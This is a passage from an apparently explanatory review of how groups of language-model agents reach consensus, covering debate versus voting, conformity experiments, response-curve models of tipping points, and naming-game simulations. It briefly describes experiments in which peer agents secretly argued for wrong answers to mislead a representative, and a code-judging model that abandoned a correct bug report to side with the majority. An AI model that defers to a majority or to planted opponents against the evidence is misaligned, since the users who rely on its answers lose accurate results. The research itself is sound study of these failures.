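| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

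*Average accuracy in per cent in the experiments of Choi, Zhu and Li. In these debates, every agent saw all the others' answers.*

Voting beat debate on average with both models, although it needed only five answers per question and even the two-round debate needed fifteen. Most of the gap with Qwen came from arithmetic, where two rounds of debate scored 76 per cent and voting scored 99. But on five of the seven benchmarks, Qwen's two-round debates equalled the vote or beat it by a few points. Voting won on five of the seven with Llama. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, did about equally well with voting and debate on the two benchmarks that Choi, Zhu and Li tried.

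Later comparisons have also mostly favoured voting over debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* gave both methods the same budget and found that, among small models, voting matched or beat debate and finished sooner. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), summarising other equal-budget work, notes that which method does better can depend on the size of the budget.

### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

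Choi, Zhu and Li explain their result with a model in which each agent responds only to how many agents it sees choose each option. Each agent holds a positive number for every option and picks an option with probability proportional to that option's number. Its belief in the right answer, *p*, is therefore the number for that answer divided by the sum of its numbers for all options. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an option's number for every agent it saw choose that option, itself included.

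Suppose five identical agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each agent's belief in the right answer, *p*, is 0.6. On average, three of the five answers in the first round will be right. An agent that sees exactly three right answers ends the round with counts of 6 and 4, so its belief is still 0.6. If all five answers are right, its belief rises to 0.8, and if all are wrong, it falls to 0.3. The average of all possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.6.

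The general proof follows the same steps. If an agent's numbers add up to *A* and it sees *n* answers, its expected new belief is (*Ap* + *nq*)/(*A* + *n*), where *p* is its current belief and *q* is the average belief of the agents it sees. When *q* equals *p*, this reduces to *p*. As long as the two stay equal, the agent's expected belief doesn't change from round to round, which makes its belief a martingale. Some debates still end in correction and others in error, but the two cancel out on average.

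A debate that leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged can still make their final vote less accurate if they converge. Suppose average accuracy stays at 60 per cent but the debate always ends in unanimity. The final vote then repeats one agent's answer and is right 60 per cent of the time, whereas a vote before the debate would have been right 68 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why longer debates did worse in the experiments.

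The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Every answer counts equally, whoever gives it, however confident that agent is and whatever argument comes with it.
- Each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it sees. This holds if all the agents start out identical and everyone sees everyone.
- Agents learn only from the tally, and gain nothing by thinking about the question again.
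- Agents choose answers in proportion to their beliefs. If they always adopted the majority's answer instead, average accuracy in the example would jump from 60 to 68 per cent after one round, though the group would only have caught up with an immediate vote.

The first of these assumptions matters most, because good arguments were the main reason to expect debate to work. The theorem shows that debate is neutral on average if arguments are useless and the other assumptions hold, but it does not prove that arguments are useless. The empirical support is that the five agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds on most benchmarks.

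Choi, Zhu and Li then tried to make the debate favour correct answers. When they stopped agents from abandoning an answer once it was right, Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8 to 82.9 per cent. This method requires already knowing the answers, so they also tried using the majority as a guide. Accuracy reached 75.2 per cent when agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers, and 75.8 per cent when agents adopted the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Both results were slightly below the 76.9 per cent of a plain vote.

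### When debate can beat a vote

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the early conformity tests described above, changed one assumption of the counting model in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026). They gave an answer more weight when the agent giving it was more confident. They prove that if confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises over the rounds. Suppose 60 per cent of answers are right, and agents give right answers an average confidence of 8 and wrong ones 5. The right answer then receives 4.8 of every 6.8 units of weight, or 71 per cent, which raises a belief of 0.6.

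Ordinary models may not meet this condition, since they often sound certain when they are wrong. They also respond inconsistently to confidence. Peers who claimed to be certain made models conform more in one of the experiments with scripted peers and less in another. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to teach agents to state their confidence accurately and to use other agents' stated confidence.

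They also tried to make the opening answers more diverse, because copies of a model are unlikely to reach the right answer by debating if none of them proposes it. They sampled ten answers and started the debate with five chosen to differ as much as possible. The share of questions with at least one correct opening answer rose from 79 to 91 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 74 to 90 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

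With both changes, the Qwen agents scored 36.1 per cent on GPQA, compared with 33.5 for a plain vote, and the Llama agents scored 35.2, compared with 29.0. On MMLU as a whole, the gains were at most half a point. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from confidence, because agents that started from diverse answers and learned only to pick the best one, without any reward for accurate confidence, scored 35.3 and 35.0 per cent on GPQA.

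Diversity can also lower accuracy. If eight of ten sampled answers are right, choosing the five most varied discards mostly right answers and keeps the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues' proof that diversity helps assumes that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. That may not hold on easier questions. On MMLU as a whole, debates that started with diverse answers but didn't use the confidence training scored about two points lower than a plain vote for both models.

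*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion by treating messages as evidence. In the paper's model, a hidden concept, such as the true cause of a failed test, determines how likely each message is. An agent multiplies the initial plausibility of each possible cause by the probability of each message it has seen, given that cause.

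In the earlier example of the coding team, suppose the two possible causes, a network fault and a rounding error, start out equally plausible. Four agents blame the network, but their reports are vague, and each is only 1.5 times as likely if the cause is the network as if it is a rounding error. Together they favour the network by 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. The fifth agent reports that the test fails only for currencies without decimal places, which is 20 times as likely if the cause is a rounding error. An agent that weighs all five reports correctly favours the rounding error by about 4 to 1, while a vote would choose the network.

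The key condition in Hu and colleagues' proof is a "correct seed", at least one opening answer that fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept. Expected correctness in the next round is then higher than it would be without that answer, and under further technical conditions the debate's final answer beats a vote on the opening answers. The proof also assumes that messages are independent once the concept is fixed. Copies of a model that share a misconception violate this assumption. If agents cannot tell a real observation from an invented one, a detailed falsehood can sway them as much as a real observation.

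Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems are compatible. Debate is neutral when agents are interchangeable and only count answers, but it can help when one agent contributes evidence the others can recognise as better. They therefore had a single agent answer first and consult peers, one at a time, only when the probabilities of the words in its answer suggested that it was unsure. This method used about 1.3 times as much text as a single agent and did better than voting or full debate on their benchmarks.

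*When Debate Helps* (2026) similarly derives that, in practice, some agent has to propose the right answer and the final choice has to depend on checking the proposals rather than counting how many agents repeat each one.

### Unanimous and wrong

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often debate ends in a wrong consensus. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debated 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered alone and then revised its answer three times. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions and ended up unanimously wrong on 469 of these (23.9 per cent). This rate ranged from 12.1 per cent in mathematics to 34.8 per cent in law.

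Not all of these cases involve silencing, since on some questions none of the three agents may have had the right answer at the start. Debate followed by a vote was the most accurate of the standard methods that Wang and colleagues compared, ahead of a vote without debate. Their three models were stronger than those of Choi, Zhu and Li and came from different developers, so the symmetry that makes debate neutral in theory was probably absent. Debate can therefore improve overall accuracy while still turning many disputes into unanimous errors.

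This makes it risky to stop a debate as soon as the agents agree, which many systems do to save time. When Wang and colleagues applied this rule, the answers settled before the last round were right 94.9 per cent of the time in mathematics but only 67.9 per cent in law. The rule also applies whether or not the agents disagreed earlier. Of the 2,195 questions on which they agreed from the start, only 117 (5.3 per cent) ended in a wrong consensus, and that outcome was more than four times as likely when they disagreed at first.

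Wang and colleagues propose using the doubts that agents still express when they agree. Each agent states a probability for every option, and the system averages them. It uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off that the right option passes about 95 per cent of the time. It then acts only if exactly one option passes, and otherwise asks a person. In the last round, more than one option passed in 81.9 per cent of the wrong consensuses and 31.9 per cent of the correct ones. Simply requiring an average probability of 95 per cent for the leading option worked about as well, catching 79.4 per cent of wrong consensuses and holding back 26.8 per cent of correct ones. The proposed system leaves a lot of work to people, and in law it settled only 6.2 per cent of questions by itself.

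Shu tested how much of the convergence comes from peers. Seven models from seven providers judged whether pieces of code were correct, then saw one another's verdicts and short excerpts of the reasoning. On the 291 pieces that Shu could follow throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent after one round, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 pieces, and the verdicts on all 22 were unanimous.

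To separate the causes, Shu repeated the first round under other conditions, with 280 pieces of code that were usable in all of them.

| What the judges saw before answering again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First, independent verdicts | 43% |
| Nothing, only a request to take a second look | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 90% |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasons | 94% |

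*Share of the 280 pieces of code on which all seven judges agreed in the experiments of Shu.*

About four-fifths of the convergence also occurred when agents reconsidered the question without peers, so most of it may not have been conformity. Showing agents their peers' real verdicts added 6 points to the effect of reconsidering alone, and showing them the peers' reasons added another 4.

Shu also reports that 89.5 per cent of the changes in the random condition went towards the random majority, and concludes that the displayed verdicts steer the judges. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each random verdict had an 82 per cent chance of being "correct", so about 99 per cent of the random majorities (ignoring ties) approved the code. Judges that merely became more lenient on a second look would also have moved towards the majority.

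Some judges did defer to the majority. One had found a real bug but dropped its objection, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". Shu also cites *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), in which majority pressure suppressed independent correction on logic puzzles.

More than half of Shu's original 600 pieces of code were excluded because at least one model's response was unreadable, and disputed pieces were excluded disproportionately often. The results therefore mostly describe easier cases, but they suggest recording the independent votes and running any outside check before the debate, while a split vote can still show which pieces to check.

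Recovering a correct minority answer after a debate is harder. Shu describes an experiment by He and colleagues (2026) in which a language model read the whole debate and could overrule the majority. Only 42.7 per cent of its reversals were right, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points. A classifier that He and colleagues trained to intervene more cautiously was right in 81.2 per cent of its reversals.

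### What sways a group or its representative

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) varied the number and ability of the debaters in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*. In more than 2,500 debates, agents argued for or against proposals such as a universal basic income, and a neutral agent, GPT-4o, chose the most persuasive speaker after each of three turns. The researchers used model size as a rough measure of ability, comparing larger and smaller models from the same provider.

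| Sides | Turns won by the side named first | If the choice of speaker were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two speakers against one, same model | 62–65% | 67% |
| One larger model against one smaller | 67% | 50% |
| Two larger models against one smaller | 79% | 67% |
| One larger model against two smaller | 62% | 33% |

*Calculated from the results of Choi, Kim and colleagues, averaging the debates in which the side named first argued for and against the proposal.*

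Choi, Kim and colleagues conclude that the neutral agent conforms both to larger groups and to more capable ones. The comparison with random choice supports only the second conclusion. Two of the three speakers belong to the larger side, so a neutral agent that picked a speaker at random would choose that side two-thirds of the time. But the neutral agent sided with a single larger model over two smaller ones almost twice as often as it would by chance. Since these questions have no right answer, the experiment cannot show whether the neutral agent was following better arguments or just more polished ones.

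In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with known answers. A representative agent read the opinions of five peers and then gave the final answer on behalf of a user. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most representatives coped with one or two such opponents, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. With five opponents, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell below 10 per cent. A representative that only counted opinions would also fail at three out of five, so the threshold suggests the agents relied heavily on the count. Replacing the representative with a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, did not remove the weakness.

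More capable opponents reduced the representative's accuracy more. A representative running on Qwen2.5 7B lost more accuracy when its three opponents were upgraded to Qwen2.5 14B, and a 14B representative did better against 7B opponents than against 14B ones. On several tasks, Qwen representatives lost more accuracy to opponents running on Qwen2.5 14B than to those running on GPT-4o, so opponents may have more influence when their model is similar to the representative's. More capable agents can help a group correct an outlier, but they also do more harm when they are wrong.

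A single opponent had more influence when it wrote more. Ko and colleagues lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, which lowered accuracy on most tasks. On BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, the smaller Qwen lost 3 to 4 points. The larger one lost about 10 points on questions that included enough information to settle the answer, but hardly any on the others. Longer arguments can also contain more reasons, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of content.

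The style of the arguments had a less consistent effect. Ko and colleagues told three opponents to stress their expertise, present a formal case or appeal to emotion. None of these styles made the opponents more effective against the smaller Qwen model. Against the larger one, expertise and formal logic lowered accuracy in every subject group of MMLU-Pro, and all three styles lowered its score by up to 7 points on BBQ questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. Ko and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to rhetoric, but this comparison covers only two versions of one model.

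Speaking order can also matter. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), groups of five GPT-3.5 agents with assigned nationalities discussed international politics, and the first speaker had an outsized influence on the group's decision. Agents also often voiced opinions during the discussion that differed from those they gave privately before and after. Baltaji and colleagues interpret this as peer pressure, but it was even more common in groups that started out unanimous, where no agent faced an opposing majority. So some of the apparent conformity was probably inconsistency, at least in this older model.

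## Mathematical models of majority-following groups

Experiments with scripted peers show how one agent responds to a fixed majority. In a population, each agent's answer also forms part of the majority that the others see, so a small change can feed back on itself. Researchers use mathematical models to work out where this feedback leads. Most of these models originally described people or magnets, but researchers have recently fitted one to language models.

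### Copying and averaging

In the voter model, a randomly chosen agent copies the current choice of another random agent, and this repeats until everyone agrees. Suppose a share *x* of a large group holds option A and the rest hold B. The next step turns a B into an A with probability (1 − *x*)*x*, and an A into a B with the same probability, so the expected share of A never changes. Since the group always ends up unanimous, A wins with a probability equal to its initial share. A lone outlier among five agents therefore wins one time in five, whether it is right or wrong. The debate theorem of Choi, Zhu and Li also relies on an expected value that stays constant. Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, shows that the time to reach agreement grows in proportion to group size. An evenly split group of 100 needs about 69 updates per agent.

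Morris DeGroot's 1974 model suits numerical estimates, such as how many hours a job will take. In each round, every agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of the estimates it sees, including its own. As Golub (2025) explains in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, the group converges on one number if every agent can influence every other, directly or indirectly, and the estimates don't cycle. That number is a weighted average of the first estimates, and an agent's weight depends on who listens to it. Suppose four agents each give half their weight to a lead agent and half to themselves, while the lead gives half to itself and an eighth to each of the others. The lead's first estimate then makes up half of the final average. It would still make up half if the lead divided the same share among a thousand others, so the group would never average away the lead's error. If the initial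 errors are independent and average zero, a growing group approaches the truth only when every agent's weight shrinks towards zero. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) gives a form of equal influence as a sufficient condition.

In both models, a majority's influence is only proportional to its size. Redner compares copying with a rule under which random groups of three adopt whichever option most of them hold. If 40 agents out of 100 start with option A, A wins 40 per cent of the time under copying but only about 2 per cent of the time under this majority rule. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics*, review a family of models that covers both kinds of behaviour. An agent switches with probability *x^q*, where *x* is now the share of its neighbours who disagree with it. Setting *q* to 1 gives plain copying. When *q* is above 1, small minorities persuade disproportionately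 few agents and the majority tends to grow. When *q* is below 1, minorities gain and the two options coexist for a long time.

### A response curve with a preference

None of these rules allows for an agent that prefers one of the options, as language models often do. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, therefore fitted a curve with a separate term for preference. They gave an agent a list of the opinions that all the others currently held and asked it to name the one it supported. The agent saw no reasons and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. A response curve gives the probability that an agent picks an option as a function of how many peers hold it. The one they fitted is

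*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh β(*m* + *h*)]

- *P*(*m*) is the probability that the agent picks option A.
- *m* is the group's balance of opinion, meaning the number of agents on A minus the number on B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone holds A, −1 if everyone holds B, and 0.2 if 60 per cent hold A.
- tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It rises fastest at zero and flattens out on both sides.
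- β, the majority force, sets how steep the S is. When β is 0, the agent picks at random whatever the others do. When β is 2, each percentage point added to A's share raises the agent's probability of picking A by up to two points.
- *h*, the bias, is the agent's lean towards A, or towards B if it is negative. It has the same units as *m*, so a majority of 55 to 45 for B exactly cancels a bias of 0.1 towards A.

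This formula also appears in physics, in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, where each atom tends to line up with the average of the others and with an outside field. In economics, *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) applies a closely related formula to people whose choices depend partly on a desire to conform, and finds that several self-consistent averages can exist once that desire is strong enough. The curve describes what agents do but not why, since an agent that treats its peers' choices as evidence and one that seeks their approval could have the same β.

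### When a group stays on the option its members disfavour

From here on, A is the option the agents prefer, so *h* is positive. At each step, one random agent sees the group's current balance and chooses again. The share of the group choosing A tends to rise when an agent's probability of picking A is higher than that share, and to fall when the probability is lower.

| Share of the group on A | Probability of picking A, *h* = 0.1 | Probability of picking A, *h* = 0.3 |
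|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 8.3% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 23.1% | 40.1% |
| 40% | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 98.8% |

*Calculated from the formula with β = 2.*

In the middle column, an agent facing an even split picks A 60 per cent of the time, and a group that starts evenly split soon moves almost entirely to A. But a group that starts on B settles with about 3.5 per cent of agents on A and the rest on B, even though its members favour A. If A's share reaches 5 per cent, an agent picks A only 3.9 per cent of the time, so the share falls again. The group moves to A only if something raises A's share above about 40 per cent.

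In the right-hand column, the probability of picking A exceeds A's share until nearly everyone holds A. A group that starts on B therefore always recovers, though slowly at first. When 15 per cent of agents hold A, an agent picks it with probability 16.8 per cent, so A's share barely grows.

To find where one kind of behaviour gives way to the other, note that the group is steady when the share on A, which is (1 + *m*)/2, equals *P*(*m*). This simplifies to

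*m* = tanh β(*m* + *h*)

Plotted against *m*, the right-hand side is a curve and the left-hand side is a diagonal line. Steady states lie where the two cross. The curve's slope is β(1 − tanh² β(*m* + *h*)), which never exceeds β. If β is at most 1, the curve is never steeper than the diagonal, so they cross only once, on the preferred side. If β is above 1, they can cross three times. The two outer crossings are then stable states near agreement on A and on B, and the middle one is the dividing line between them.

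A larger bias moves the curve to the left, which brings the dividing line and the disfavoured state closer together. At the boundary they merge, and the curve just touches the diagonal. Two conditions hold there:

1. The slope is 1. Since tanh β(*m* + *h*) equals *m* at a steady state, this means β(1 − *m*²) = 1. On the disfavoured side, *m* is therefore −√(1 − 1/β).
2. The state is steady. Applying artanh, the inverse of tanh, to both sides of the steady-state equation gives artanh *m* = β(*m* + *h*), or *h* = (1/β) artanh *m* − *m*.

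Putting the first result into the second gives the largest bias at which a group can remain stuck:

*h*ᶜ = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the boundary is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27, so the group stays stuck when *h* is 0.1 and recovers when it is 0.3. The group stays stuck only if β is above 1 and *h* is below the boundary.

The boundary rises quickly with the majority force, from 0.14 when β is 1.5 to 0.43 when β is 3. When β is 3, a group can get stuck on B even if its members pick A up to 93 per cent of the time when they see an even split. A test with evenly split peers can't show whether a group could get stuck, because it measures only the product of β and *h*. Agents with a β of 0.5 and an *h* of 0.4 also pick A 60 per cent of the time in that test, but a group of them never gets stuck. Measuring β and *h* separately requires showing the agent several different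 majorities.

The equations are exact only for very large groups. In a finite group, the stuck state eventually ends because enough agents happen to pick A at about the same time to carry the group over the dividing line. The average time this takes grows exponentially with group size. In the example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, every ten additional agents make it roughly five times as long.

### Committed agents and tipping points

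De Marzo and colleagues add committed agents, which never change their choice, by separating what the ordinary agents choose from what they see. Suppose there are *z* committed agents for every ordinary one, all of them on B. If *m* is the balance among the ordinary agents, the balance that everyone sees is

*M* = (*m* − *z*)/(1 + *z*)

The ordinary agents respond to *M*, so they are steady when *m* = tanh β(*M* + *h*). Combining the two equations and solving for *z* gives

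*z* = [tanh β(*M* + *h*) − *M*]/(1 + *M*)

This is the number of committed agents, per ordinary agent, needed to hold the visible balance at *M*. In the example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, a group without committed agents settles at a balance of 0.97, with nearly everyone on A. Holding the balance at 0.5 takes 22 committed agents per 100 ordinary ones, holding it at 0.25 takes 28, and holding it at 0.1 would take 25. The number needed peaks at about 28.4 per 100. With more committed agents than that, the group has no steady state on the preferred side and moves to B.

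Just below this tipping point, about 80 per cent of the ordinary agents still choose A, but just above it the share eventually falls to about 3 per cent. Someone who watched only the majority's choice would see little warning of this change.

The calculation for the opposite case, where committed agents on A try to bring a stuck group back, is the same with the signs changed:

*z* = [*M* − tanh β(*M* + *h*)]/(1 − *M*)

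From the stuck state, this reaches a maximum of about 10.9 committed agents per 100 ordinary ones when *M* is close to −0.5. Restoring the preferred state takes fewer than half as many committed agents as overturning it, because the bias now favours the state they support.

These figures are ratios of committed agents to ordinary agents. As shares of the whole population, the two tipping points are about 22 and 10 per cent. Centola and colleagues reported their thresholds for people as shares of the whole group, so only these shares are comparable with theirs.

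If 30 committed agents per 100 push the group to B and then leave, the ordinary agents stay on B because each still sees a large majority there, even if none remembers what happened. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. It also appears while committed agents are present. With 20 committed agents per 100 on B, about 93 per cent of the ordinary agents choose A if the group started on A, but only about 3 per cent do if it started on B. When *h* is 0.3, however, the group returns to A after the committed agents leave, no matter how many there were.

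### Steep and shallow response curves

The same result holds for response curves other than tanh. Suppose a group is at a steady state and the share of its members choosing B rises by one percentage point. The disturbance dies away if this raises each agent's probability of choosing B by less than a point, and grows if it raises that probability by more. A steady state is therefore stable when the slope of the response curve there is below 1 and unstable when it is above 1. A group can have two stable states only if the slope of its curve is above 1 somewhere between them. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, the group has a single steady state and returns to it after any temporary pressure.

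The curve must have a steep stretch for there to be two stable states, but a steep stretch is not sufficient. With β = 2, the curve has the same maximum slope whether *h* is 0.1 or 0.3, but when *h* is 0.3 the steep part lies well above the diagonal, so there is only one stable state.

The same approach gives tipping points for other rules. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, study agents that remember the last few opinions they heard and voice the most frequent one. An agent that remembers only one opinion repeats what it last heard, as in the voter model. Its response curve is the diagonal, with a slope of 1, so agents don't favour the majority opinion and even a tiny committed minority eventually wins. If agents remember three opinions, the curve is steeper than 1 in the middle, and the method gives a tipping point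 of one-ninth of the population (about 11 per cent). With five opinions, it is about 16.5 per cent. This fits the finding of Centola and colleagues that shorter memories lower the tipping point.

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, give an example of a shallow curve. Their agents decided whether to dismiss security alerts, and each remembered its five latest encounters. In the fitted curve, one more remembered dismissal raised the probability of dismissing an alert by at most 18 points. If the group's dismissal rate rises by one percentage point, an agent remembers 0.05 more dismissals on average, which raises its own probability by at most 0.904 points. Because this is below 1, the curve implies that the group has one stable state and recovers after an attack. However, the uncertainty range for the 0.904 figure extends above 1, so the data don't rule out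 a second stable state.

A group with only one stable state can still move far under pressure. If the slope is 0.9, a push that directly changes each agent's probability by one percentage point changes it by another 0.9 points through the agents' influence on one another, then by 0.81, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten points, if the slope stays about the same. Recovery is also slow when the slope is near 1. At 0.9, each round removes only about a tenth of the remaining disturbance. In a short experiment, such a group may be hard to distinguish from one that would not recover at all.

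### What the models leave out

Like the counting model of debate, the response curve does not account for the reasons that agents give. Magistrali and Shani found that letting agents see one another's reasons could weaken the influence of committed agents, which a curve based only on counts would not predict. One could fit a separate curve for agents that see reasons, but it would hold only for arguments of similar quality.

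The equations also assume that every agent sees every other agent. Redner describes a network in which one central agent is linked to all the others, which are linked only to it. Under the copying rule, if the central agent holds B and all the others hold A, the group settles on B half the time, however many others there are. An outlier may therefore have much more influence if it coordinates a team of coding agents than if it is one of the agents being coordinated.

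El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, tested how much the network matters when agents exchange short written arguments. Each agent had its own persona or expertise, and its prompt separated messages from friendly and unfriendly agents. The researchers fitted one S-shaped curve that used these links and another that used only the group's average opinion, then compared how well each predicted an agent's next opinion. On a measure where guessing scores about 50, the curve with links scored between 75 and 86 across four models, and the curve based on the average scored between 54 and 74. The gap may be smaller when prompts do not label peers as friendly or unfriendly, but the results show that a similar curve can still be useful when agents give reasons, provided it includes who is talking to whom.

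Agents may also differ in how readily they change their minds. Redner reviews a version of the voter model in which an option's chance of winning depends on both the number and the stubbornness of its supporters. If 10 agents favour one option and switch only a tenth as often as the 90 who favour the other, they count for as much as 100 ordinary agents. Their option then wins 53 per cent of the time, even though none of them is committed in the strict sense of never switching.

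Agents may also follow some peers and move away from others, a case Volpe (2026) analyses in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*. A table of slopes, one for each pair of agent types, then replaces the single slope. For example, in a population of two groups, an agent's probability of choosing A might rise by 0.6 percentage points for each additional percentage point of its own group that chooses A, and fall by 0.5 for each additional point of the other group. If both groups shift towards A by a point, the net response is only 0.1, and the shift dies away. If one group shifts towards A and the other towards B by the same amount, each group's response is 1.1 in the direction of its shift, and they move further apart. The population can therefore split into two opposed camps even though neither influence alone exceeds 1. Soffer and colleagues used group labels to show that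 language models respond to such distinctions between peers.

Finally, *h* measures what agents prefer, which may not be true or desirable. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The term fits if agents lean towards the right answer, because the group is then stuck on a wrong one, and a few committed agents could rescue it. If the agents share a misconception, the same equations describe a group returning to the wrong answer it prefers, and committed agents who know better would have to overcome the bias as well as the majority. Neither description applies when there is no right answer, as in a choice between cats and dogs.

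Whether an agent's answer is correct might also affect how strongly it influences others. On mathematics problems, El and colleagues found that agents who currently held the correct answer had more influence than those with a wrong one, and that majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. A curve that gives every peer equal weight would leave out this advantage and could overestimate how easily a group gets stuck on an error that its members can check.

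## Simulated populations left to settle by themselves

The equations in the previous section predict where a group ends up if its members follow a given rule. To find out what language models do, researchers simulate populations in which every agent can change its answer and none is instructed to push a particular one.

### The naming game

In the naming game, agents have to arrive at a shared name with nobody in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 copies of one model. The rules are much like those of Centola and colleagues' experiment with people. Agents meet in random pairs, each choose one of ten letters, and gain 100 points if they match or lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt lists both players' choices and the points from its last five encounters. It doesn't mention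 a wider group, so an agent has a reason to match its next partner but no reason to seek general agreement.

The populations still reached general agreement. Several letters were about equally common at first, and then one replaced all the others. Populations running on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached agreement by the fifteenth round of play, while those running on the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds, and groups that chose from all 26 letters reached agreement too.

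This is a convention in Lewis's sense, since the agents are rewarded for agreeing and the choice of letter is arbitrary. It reveals little about conformity on questions of fact, because copying the last partner is a good strategy in this game.

### A bias that a test of one agent misses

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, although each letter should be chosen about equally often if the letters were interchangeable. Individual agents' preferences sometimes explained this. Agents with empty memories overwhelmingly picked A when offered the whole alphabet, and their groups settled on A. But groups also favoured particular letters when individual agents had no detectable preference.

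Flint Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause by reducing the choice to two options, Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B agents with no memory picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, close enough to half to be chance, but groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents still favoured M.

The difference came from how agents responded to their first few encounters. After one match, an agent kept its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and after one mismatch it switched 97.3 per cent of the time. Agents treated the two letters almost alike after one encounter, but not after two mismatches. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time. An agent with the reverse history went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, agents chose M 56.3 per cent of the time in their third encounter. Each additional M then makes it more likely that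 the next partner remembers M, so the bias toward M grows.

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that arises without individual bias. That is accurate if individual bias means the preference of an agent with an empty memory. But the asymmetry is present in a single agent, and a researcher could find it by showing one agent the right two encounters, without running a population.

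### How group size turns a tendency into a certainty

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely a model was to pick each of two words, given every memory it could have. Each encounter has four possible results, so there are 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024). Testing an agent with an empty memory covers only one of these. The researchers then simulated the game by looking up these probabilities instead of querying the model, which made it practical to simulate groups of thousands of agents. They confirmed that the results closely matched runs with live models.

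The experiments used four models and eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "man" and "woman". In groups of 24, interaction often amplified a preference that single agents already had. It also created preferences where single agents had none, and sometimes reversed existing ones, so that groups settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured.

For comparison, they used a simpler version of the game, which the preprint (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes. One agent says a word from its list. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete every other word, and if not, the listener adds it. An agent with both words on its list says one of them with a fixed probability. Groups of these simple agents can amplify a preference but cannot create or reverse one. Creating or reversing a preference therefore depends on how language models respond to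 their memories, as with the two mismatches above.

Group size decided how reliably the favoured word won. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African":

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

*Percentage of the runs that reached consensus (Flint and colleagues, 2026).*

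Luck in the first few encounters largely decides the result in a group of three. In a group of a thousand, the luck averages out, and the effect of even a slight asymmetry in the agents' responses has time to accumulate. Either word may still be stable once everyone uses it, but all large groups start with empty memories, so they all drift toward the same word.

Above a critical group size, every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. That size ranged from two agents (Llama 3.1 70B choosing between "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen's QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White"). Group size could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more had the opposite preference. Results for one model did not carry over to others. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but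 groups running on Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

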